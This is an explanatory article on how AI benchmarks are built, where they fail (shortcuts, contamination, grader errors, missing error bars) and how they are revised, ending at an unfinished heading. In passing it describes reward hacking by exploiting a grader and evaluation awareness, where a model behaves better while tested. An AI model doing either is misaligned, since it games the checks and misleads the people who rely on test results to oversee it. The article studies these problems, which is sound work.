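# Test suites for AI systems: how they are built, what they miss and how they are revised

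## What a test of an AI system consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a grading rule, used to compare AI systems. A test case can be a sum, a photograph, a broken computer program or a request for help with a crime. Researchers run every system on the same cases, grade the answers and publish a score, usually the percentage of cases passed. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and the scores also inform decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. Since the 2010s, researchers have repeatedly found that a system can pass a test without having what the test was meant to measure, and they have then repaired, replaced or withdrawn the test.

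### Why evaluators rely on samples

Some ordinary software can be proved correct, which is better than trying examples. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a programmer can write down exactly what it must do (return the same numbers in ascending order), and a mathematician can prove that the code does this for every possible list. This method, called formal verification, needs a formal specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines as a precise, mathematical statement of what the system should do.

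Another example from the same paper is the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing a specification for perception tasks of this kind "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The toolkit instead uses a specification for the whole system that contains the component. This is reasonable for a car, where "keep this far from pedestrians" can be expressed as a distance, but it is much less helpful for a program that drafts emails.

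*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives two reasons why tasks such as translation and email drafting are hard to specify. The first is that the specification may be too long. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that for many tasks even the shortest complete specification would exceed a million lines of code. The second is that people disagree about what they want. For example, two competent translators will differ over the same sentence and have no rule to settle the disagreement.

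Modern AI systems can do these tasks because nobody had to write the rule. Deep-learning models learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections until the outputs improve. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, learn this way from huge quantities of text. Researchers can inspect the numbers in the finished model, but so far they mostly recognise small things. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that they have found mechanisms for the Golden Gate Bridge and for addition, but nothing comparably solid for "reasoning".

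Evaluators test an AI system by giving it problems and checking its answers, because they can't read its workings and nobody can write down a general rule for correct reasoning. Anybody can check whether a particular sum is right without such a rule.

### GSM8K, taken apart

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. They set aside 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one of the training problems: Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends in April and half as many clips in May, so how many did she sell altogether? (48 + 24 = 72.)

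Even a benchmark this simple has four parts, and each can go wrong without the others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as its worked example, and the four parts here follow its division, with slightly different names.

The target is the ability or conduct that the makers want to measure. In GSM8K, it is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is what the system has to do, which in GSM8K is to answer short word problems that take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes. GSM8K's grader compares only the final number with the answer key. The claim is what people conclude from the score. Cobbe and colleagues thought the problems useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models, which is a broader claim than that a model answers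 grade-school arithmetic problems correctly.

Contractors wrote the problems, some starting from suggestions generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. Other contractors then solved every problem afresh, and the team fixed or discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. A second round on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. Cobbe and colleagues use that figure to estimate how many problems are broken or ambiguous, and say that subtler errors may be more common.

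A test also includes a harness, the software around the model during the test: its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Readers usually can't tell from a score what harness was used. Language models of 2021 were bad at arithmetic, so Cobbe and colleagues built in a calculator that took over whenever the model wrote out a calculation in the right format. Fixing bugs in their first calculator raised one set of scores by about 1%, with no change to the model. Bean and colleagues would prefer to include such a tool in the benchmark itself, so that differences between laboratories' calculators don't affect comparisons of their models.

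They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are uneasy when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Cobbe and colleagues themselves say that the difficulty lies partly in interpreting the question and partly in reasoning through the steps. Readers cannot tell from a single percentage which of these two abilities a failing model lacks.

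### Construct validity

Psychologists were trying to measure things they couldn't observe directly long before AI researchers were. They infer a personality trait from answers to a questionnaire, much as AI researchers infer reasoning ability from a model's answers to a benchmark. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the trait or ability being measured. There are several kinds, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another.

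Face validity, the weakest kind, means that a test looks like a test of its target, as GSM8K plainly does. Content validity means that the cases cover all the important parts of the target. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

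Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use, and predictive validity is how well its scores forecast later performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release test results to reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice.

Convergent validity means that scores on a test rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same target. Discriminant validity means that they do not rise and fall with scores on tests of something else. These correlations are easy to collect for AI systems, because one model can be run on many benchmarks, but they are hard to interpret. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that bigger models do better at nearly everything. When he applied a standard psychological method for extracting abilities from a table of scores,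 the dominant "ability" looked like a stand-in for model size. Correlation is therefore weaker evidence that two benchmarks measure the same ability than it first appears, since their scores can agree closely without any particular ability in common.

Reliability is different from all of these and only means that repeating the test gives the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure.

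Philosophers of psychology disagree about what makes a test of "reasoning" fully valid, and Freiesleben sorts them into three camps. For Borsboom, the ability must exist inside the test-taker and cause the score. That is a demanding condition for a language model, because so little of what is inside one can be identified. Messick and Kane ask only whether the evidence supports the way people use the score, which is practical but leaves open what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl, who started the discussion in 1955, define an ability by its place in a network of relations, so reasoning is whatever relates in the expected ways to sequence puzzles, syllogisms, working memory and so on.

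Freiesleben sides with Cronbach and Meehl, and recommends that researchers draw the network of abilities before they write any test questions, starting from a well-supported map of human abilities. He concedes that the abilities of language models may be related to each other differently, but replies that people who read "this model can reason" will understand the word in its human sense anyway. That is a fair point about readers, but it doesn't show that the human map fits language models, and Kearns's result about model size is a reason to doubt that it does.

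### The review of 445 benchmarks

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the largest check so far of how much attention benchmark makers give these matters. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Each paper had one expert reader, who filled in a long questionnaire about it.

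Reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined their target. They judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Among the makers, 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is readily available, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. For grading, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, as GSM8K does. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

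These figures are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers and agreed 68.1% of the time across all the questions. Their kappa averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bean and colleagues call this moderate, but agreement was far lower on several of the headline questions.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement on that question | Kappa |
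|---|---|---|---|
| Paper defines its target | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| Definition is contested (of those given) | 47.8% | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Convenience sampling, solely / partly | 12.3% / 27.0% | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| Exact matching, at least partly | 81.3% | 55.4% | 0.512 |
| Statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% | none reported | none reported |
| Evidence for validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.305 |

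In the top row, two experts reading the same paper agreed on whether it contained a definition barely more often than they would have by chance, which is startling for what sounds like a question of fact. The reporting also contains slips. The appendix counts 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would put the contested share above half. A later passage gives convenience sampling as 27.0% in total, but the results section implies about 39%.

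The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and anything after 2024. The screening model may have discarded relevant papers too; in a trial on 50 papers, it wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged. The percentages are best read as the considered impressions of people who know the field. The general finding that nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere probably does not depend on the exact numbers. The finding on statistics concerns something readers can usually see in the paper, but its precision is unknown without an agreement figure.

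### How precise a score is

The missing statistics are not hard to supply. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from draw to draw, is

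SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 80%, give or take 3.5 points. To halve that margin, the test's makers would need four times as many questions.

The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both scores have sampling error. If evaluators test the models independently, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models near 80% on 500 questions each, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the 95% margin is about 5. On such a test, chance could easily produce a gap like 84% against 80%.

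Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question makes the comparison more precise with little extra work. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Miller's formula subtracts a term for the correlation between the two sets of answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin in the example shrinks from 5 points to about 3.5, so the four-point lead is now just larger than the margin.

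Related questions increase the standard error of a score. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this with real data, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalyses one public leaderboard comparing several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The share may be higher or lower on other leaderboards.

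The formula for the standard error also assumes that test items were drawn at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling, even in part. When a benchmark's makers use whatever items are available, the standard error still describes the noise in the score, but it doesn't account for bias in how the items were selected or for errors in the answer key. An error bar is therefore best treated as the minimum uncertainty in a score.

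### What happens when people aim at the score

Developers see how their models score on a test and work to raise those scores. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

In the GSM8K paper, Cobbe and colleagues had one model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second, the verifier, to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. They kept the solution that the verifier scored highest. The share of problems solved rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then began to fall. They attribute the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier's score tracks correctness for ordinary solutions, but choosing the highest score from a very large set favours solutions that the verifier overrates.

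A whole field's techniques can become specialized to a popular benchmark without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues describe how this happens when researchers keep the techniques that raise the score and drop the rest.

The problem about Natalia's clips can illustrate most of the ways a score can differ from what it is meant to measure. Suppose a model writes that she sold 24 clips in April and 48 in May. It has misread the problem, but the grader accepts its answer because the total is still 72. This is a false pass, in which the grader marks an answer as correct although it does not do what the task asked. In a false fail, the grader rejects a good answer, such as "seventy-two" under a rule that accepts only digits, or a right answer where the key is wrong.

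A shortcut is a cue in the test cases that lets a model find the right answer without the ability being tested. If "altogether" nearly always signalled addition in a set of word problems, a model could score well by spotting the word. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so the model may remember an answer instead of calculating it. Test makers can guard against this by keeping some test cases private, as a held-out set. GSM8K had no held-out set, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely because models did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same type.

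Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. A model has few ways to do this on GSM8K, where it can only type a number, but a system that can edit files on the computer where the grader runs has many.

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling is often below 100%. If 1.7% of GSM8K's problems are broken, the difference between a model that scores 98% and one that scores 99% may reflect the broken problems more than mathematical ability.

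### Ability and conduct

GSM8K tests ability, meaning whether the system can solve the task. Other benchmarks test conduct, meaning whether the system behaves as its makers intend, for instance by refusing to help with an attack or by telling a user an unwelcome truth. The two can differ, because a model may be able to do something harmful and almost never do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "capabilities" and "propensities".

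Tests of ability and tests of conduct support different conclusions. One genuine success is good evidence that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators asked in the wrong way. In a test of conduct, one harmful answer proves that the model can behave badly, but a thousand good answers do not establish how it will respond to the next request. Casper and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

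A model that behaves well in all 500 cases of a conduct test may still fail in use. The standard error formula is no use here because it gives zero. The true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6% and still leave a 5% chance of the model passing every case. At that rate, it would fail in about 6,000 of a million conversations like those in the test.

Some real users deliberately look for a system's failures, so real users are not a random sample. Casper and colleagues mention a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

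Conduct tests also have a difficulty that arithmetic tests do not. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better during the test than afterwards. Recognising a test can make a model more polite while the test lasts, but it does not by itself help the model solve an arithmetic problem.

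## Language-inference tests: right answers from the wrong cues

Some of the clearest examples of shortcuts come from tests of natural language inference. In these tests, a system receives two sentences, A and B, and decides whether A entails B (if A is true, B must be true), contradicts it (if A is true, B must be false) or leaves it open, which researchers label "neutral". For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs may not be puppies and there may be no stick.

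*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a benchmark built from photo captions. About 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs of captions, roughly a hundred times as many as any similar collection. Four more workers labeled each pair in a sample of about a tenth, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs. The labels were good, and the problems later found with SNLI had little to do with them.

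Within two years, the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman responded with MultiNLI (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017), which has 433,000 pairs and takes sentence A from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI but only about 72% on MultiNLI. The new sentences were more varied, but workers still read sentence A and wrote one sentence B for each label.

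### Answering without sentence A

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on sentence B alone. Nobody can do the task properly without sentence A, because "There are animals outdoors" might be true, false or undetermined depending on what sentence A says. The classifier still scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about 34% and 35% for always giving the most common label.

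It could do this because the workers had habits. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero if a word is no more common under that label than overall. About a third of the pairs are contradictions, so a word with 90% of its uses in contradictions would get log(0.9 / 0.33), or log 2.7. (They also added 100 to every count, so that rare words could not top the list by luck.)

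Words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction, because the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Entailments used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral sentences often added a reason or purpose, and they were longer. The example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues think it primed the workers. Each of the five words that most strongly indicated contradiction in MultiNLI occurred in fewer than 8% of the contradictions, so the classifier had to combine many weak cues.

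Other benchmarks had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues ran a similar check on ten inference datasets in 2018, and that on six of them, models given only sentence B did better than always guessing the most common label.

An ordinary test could not have exposed these cues. Researchers usually collect one pool of items, train on most of it and test on the rest, so a cue in the training items is just as useful in the test items. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes the same problem in fake-news and sarcasm detection, where text length revealed the answer. It recommends also testing on a separately collected dataset and checking how much accuracy depends on length.

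To test whether full models actually use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test into "easy" items, which the sentence-B classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three models they retested, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. DIIN clearly used other information too, since the sentence-B classifier scores zero on the hard items by construction.

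*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a more favourable result for newer models. When researchers removed sentence A from the MultiNLI test items, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all fell to about 35% accuracy, no better than always choosing the most common label, while an older network still scored 45%. This is only weak evidence that the newer models don't rely on cues in sentence B, because a model that has always been given two sentences may answer arbitrarily when one is missing and still rely on a cue such as "never" when both are present.

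Deleting the easy items would not have fixed the benchmark either. If evaluators remove every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in entailments and neutral pairs, and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

### HANS, where word overlap gives the wrong answer

A model can also take a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of sentence B appear in sentence A. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, sentence A has a negation that sentence B lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not".

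Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs in which every word of B appears in A. In half of them B follows from A, and in the other half it does not. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. One template yields this item:

1. The template is "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]", followed by "The [noun 2] [verb]".
2. The program fills it in. Sentence A is "The doctor near the actor danced", and sentence B is "The actor danced".
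3. A careful reader looks for the subject of "danced" and finds the doctor. The words "near the actor" only identify which doctor, so the actor may have danced or not, and B does not follow.
4. A model that relies on overlap finds "the actor danced" word for word in sentence A and answers "entailment", which is wrong.
5. HANS has only two labels, so the grader counts either "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Both would have passed.

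McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that sentence B is always plausible. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" without using sentence A.

All four models tested were trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. All four scored above 90% on the HANS items where B follows from A. The table gives their scores on the items where B does not follow, for three versions of the shortcut: B reuses A's words in any order, B is an unbroken run of words from A, or B is a complete grammatical unit of A, such as a clause. Guessing would score 50%.

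| Model | MultiNLI test | Any order | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads in sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT scored 6% on the template with the dancing doctor. Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores near 50%, which would suggest guessing, because they show that the models were following a rule.

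HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether B followed (75%) or not (77%), so they were not making the models' mistake.

### Did training on HANS-like items teach inference?

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to the training data and retrained the models. BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%. Its MultiNLI score only went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so someone looking only at MultiNLI would not have noticed the fault or that retraining had fixed it.

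A score of 100% might only mean that BERT had memorised the templates. To check, the researchers repeated the training five times, each time withholding six templates and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results on the withheld items, before and after the extra training.

| Withheld construction | Score where B does not follow | Score where B follows |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase such as "behind the manager", with B's words in a new order or with gaps | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
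| "Probably" / "certainly" | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| "Said that" / "remembered that" | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| "Unless" / "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Passive ("were helped by") | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The top two rows look like real learning, since BERT got better at rejecting false inferences and kept accepting good ones. In the "unless" row, BERT correctly answered that "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not imply that the senators ran. But it also wrongly answered that "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" does not imply that the banker ran. It had started answering "non-entailment" to nearly everything of this shape, and half of those answers happened to be right, so the left half of the row would look even better than the top two rows if read alone.

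The two kinds of passive item were withheld in separate runs, so every passive BERT trained on in a given run had the same answer. The extra training removed one shortcut, but BERT apparently learned another, which was to give that answer for all passives. McCoy and colleagues give this explanation for the passives where B follows.

They also tested BERT on another research group's items, which make comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") and use vocabulary that HANS does not. On items where B does not follow, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short. What BERT learned from the repair carries over to new material, but much less than its perfect HANS score suggests.

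Removing the cue from the training data does not work much better than adding counterexamples. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025), researchers deleted the MultiNLI training items that paired high overlap with entailment or negation in B with contradiction. A model trained in the ordinary way on the remaining items scored 54.3% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. A model trained on the same data with a method designed to counter shortcuts scored 71.9%.

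HANS scores also depend on the training procedure. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on the MultiNLI data for only a few passes, as was usual. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) followed that setup with three passes, and notes that training for more than ten improves HANS scores significantly. A low score therefore reflects both the model and its training, and does not show a fixed limit of BERT or MultiNLI.

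Researchers still use HANS to test methods for stopping models from relying on shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, scores between 1% and 10% on the three groups where B does not follow, much as it did in 2019. The best overall method in its comparison raised those scores to 55%, 19% and 35%, with large differences between training runs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds countermeasures one at a time. The first lowered the HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%, but six together raised it to 62.3%. A method that knew in advance which shortcut HANS targets scored 69.8%, but developers of a new system don't usually have that advantage.

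### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the human baseline

While some researchers were looking for the shortcuts that models used, model scores were approaching human ones. GLUE, released in 2018, averaged scores on nine language tasks, including MultiNLI. The best model score was 70.0 at launch and 83.9 on 24 May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put human performance at 87.1. The people tested were non-experts who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples. By early July 2019, a model had reached 88.4.

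Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, replaced GLUE with eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. They asked other researchers for proposals and received about 30. After discarding the unsuitable ones, they tested BERT and people, either volunteers or paid workers, on the rest, and dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. Humans scored 89.8 on the final set, and the team's best BERT system scored 71.5.

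They also fixed a fault in one GLUE task, where sentences from the training items reappeared in the development items with the opposite answer. A system that memorised the training data could score far below chance, and many entrants submitted the most common label for every item.

Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE less than two years after its release. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, as Endicott reported in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, and a combination of Microsoft's DeBERTa models scored 90.3 the next day. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, which was 0.1 points above the human score. Microsoft called this a milestone towards general AI, but added that the model was "by no means" at human level in understanding language. Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's makers, told VentureBeat in *AI models from Microsoft and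 Google already surpass human performance* that the benchmark could detect little further progress. No successor was planned for the near term.

The human score that models were measured against was imprecise. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that models answered the full test while humans mostly answered a small sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the sample was 100 items, or 3% of the test. By Miller's formula for the standard error, the human score of 89% has a margin of about 6 points either way. Averaging over eight tasks shrinks the margin, but a lead of 0.1 points is still too small to be meaningful.

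Declerck and colleagues suspect that pay, which averaged $3.60 an hour, also contributed to workers' modest score on one news-reading task. The researchers found wrong and ambiguous answers in the key as well. A model can pick up spurious patterns that lead it to the official answer on such items, but a careful reader has no reason to choose that answer.

Wang and colleagues chose SuperGLUE's tasks mainly for difficulty, but a difficult task can still contain shortcuts. The high scores of 2021 therefore did not show how the models were getting their answers.

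### Items written to make a model fail

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents ANLI, a test designed to stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark. Writers see a model's responses as they try to write inference items that it gets wrong. The researchers then set aside a new test set, train a new model and start another round against it. ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty. Dynabench, a 2021 platform, extended the approach to question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

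If a model answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "never", a writer can soon discover this and write an entailment example containing "never". The writer doesn't need a theory of the shortcut beforehand, unlike McCoy and colleagues, who needed one to build HANS.

Declerck and colleagues object that items written to beat a model depend on that model. Writers may keep exploiting a few weaknesses, and rare constructions may become far more common in the test than in ordinary language. Selecting items that a model fails can also let in items whose answer key is wrong.

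ANLI's design and results partly answer this criticism. Each round used a new model, so no single model's quirks shaped the whole set. Training on ANLI also improved results on several other inference benchmarks, which would be surprising if the items captured only the oddities of a few models. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled the development items by hand according to the kind of inference each requires, so readers can check which kinds dominate. Even so, adversarial tests like ANLI are better for finding faults than for estimating how often users will meet them, because their items are not a fair sample of ordinary language. A score of 50% on such a test does not mean that the model gets half of ordinary inferences wrong.

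Contrast sets and CheckList, two methods from 2020, change one property of a test item at a time. For a contrast set, experts edit an existing item slightly so that the right answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes too. In an example from McCoy and colleagues' paper, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. CheckList also includes edits that should not change the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another.

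A system that gives the same answer to every item is perfectly consistent under harmless edits, so evaluators have to report accuracy alongside consistency. SuperGLUE, for example, includes a check for gender bias made of paired items that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Wang and colleagues' best BERT system gave the same answer to both items in 99.4% of the pairs, but its accuracy was 51.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

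### Shortcuts in current models

Contamination makes shortcuts harder to diagnose in large language models. Researchers can look for shortcuts by damaging the test items. In 2021 and 2022, Talman and colleagues deleted all the nouns or verbs from items, or shuffled the words. Models trained on MultiNLI kept most of their accuracy, even though human readers found many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label. With a large language model, the same result could mean that the model has memorised the original item and recognises what is left of it.

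*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) separates these explanations by using items that the models had not seen. All eight large language models in the study showed the same shortcut pattern on these items, so memory of the test cannot be the whole explanation. The paper also cautions that robustness to damaged input does not by itself prove either understanding or memorisation, and this applies to most work of this kind.

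People still have to think of a shortcut, or stumble on it, before they can test for it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that methods for tracing a trained model's internal workings could identify shortcut reasoning without anyone guessing it first, measure how much the model uses it, and then patch it. For language inference, this is still a proposal.

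## HumanEval: too few test cases to catch wrong programs

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, grades model-written programs by running them and comparing their output with the right answer. It was a standard test of code-writing models for several years, but it missed many wrong programs because it ran each one on too few inputs.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a language model trained on public code. The benchmark has 164 problems. In each one, the model sees the first line of a function in the programming language Python and a short description of what the function should do. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, so [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. (Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions.) The model writes the rest of the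 function. The grader then runs the function on a few inputs, 7.7 per problem on average, and accepts it if every output is right. Programmers also call each of these runs a test case, but "check" avoids confusion with the problems.

Earlier grading methods measured how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher similarity scores than correct ones. They wrote all the problems by hand because the public code used to train Codex already contained solutions to many published exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none.

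### Several attempts per problem

HumanEval scores usually appear as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Writing exactly k programs and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead had the model write n programs per problem (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

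If a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Treating each attempt as having a 30% chance of success gives 1 − 0.7², or 51%. That is too low on average because it allows for drawing the same program twice, and a second copy adds no new chance of success.

Codex's score rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 72.3% with 100 in the paper's results table (the abstract gives 70.2%). A programmer with 100 candidate programs would still have to find a correct one. Codex-S, a version with further training, scored 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among its programs and 44.5% when its own probabilities were used.

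### The arithmetic of false passes

Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a share q of all possible inputs. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) calls this share the failure rate. If the checks are n independent random draws from those inputs, the program passes all of them with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Failure rate | Chance of passing 8 checks | Chance of passing 600 checks |
|---|---|---|
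| 20% | 17% | practically zero |
| 2% | 85% | about 5 in a million |
| 0.1% | 99% | 55% |

Eight checks catch programs that fail on many inputs but miss most of those that fail on only a few. Even 600 checks miss more than half of the programs that fail on one input in a thousand.

Real checks aren't chosen at random, so they can work worse or better than the formula suggests. They work worse if they are all similar. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) collects studies in which the inputs that break a program tended to lie close together. A check close to one that passed therefore adds little, and *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) concludes that testers should try inputs farther away.

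Tests work better than random inputs when someone has chosen them by thinking about where programs go wrong. If a function fails only at zero, inputs drawn at random from the whole numbers up to a billion would almost never expose the bug, but a test at zero always will. The same is true of empty lists and other edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a function has to handle.

HumanEval's tests miss some wrong programs. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports that a manual review of programs from six models found 19 that passed every test but were still wrong. One, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, failed when the input was zero, which none of the tests for that problem tried. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), researchers flipped an operator in HumanEval's reference solutions, such as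 changing "not equal" to "equal", and five of the altered solutions still passed the tests.

### How EvalPlus generates checks

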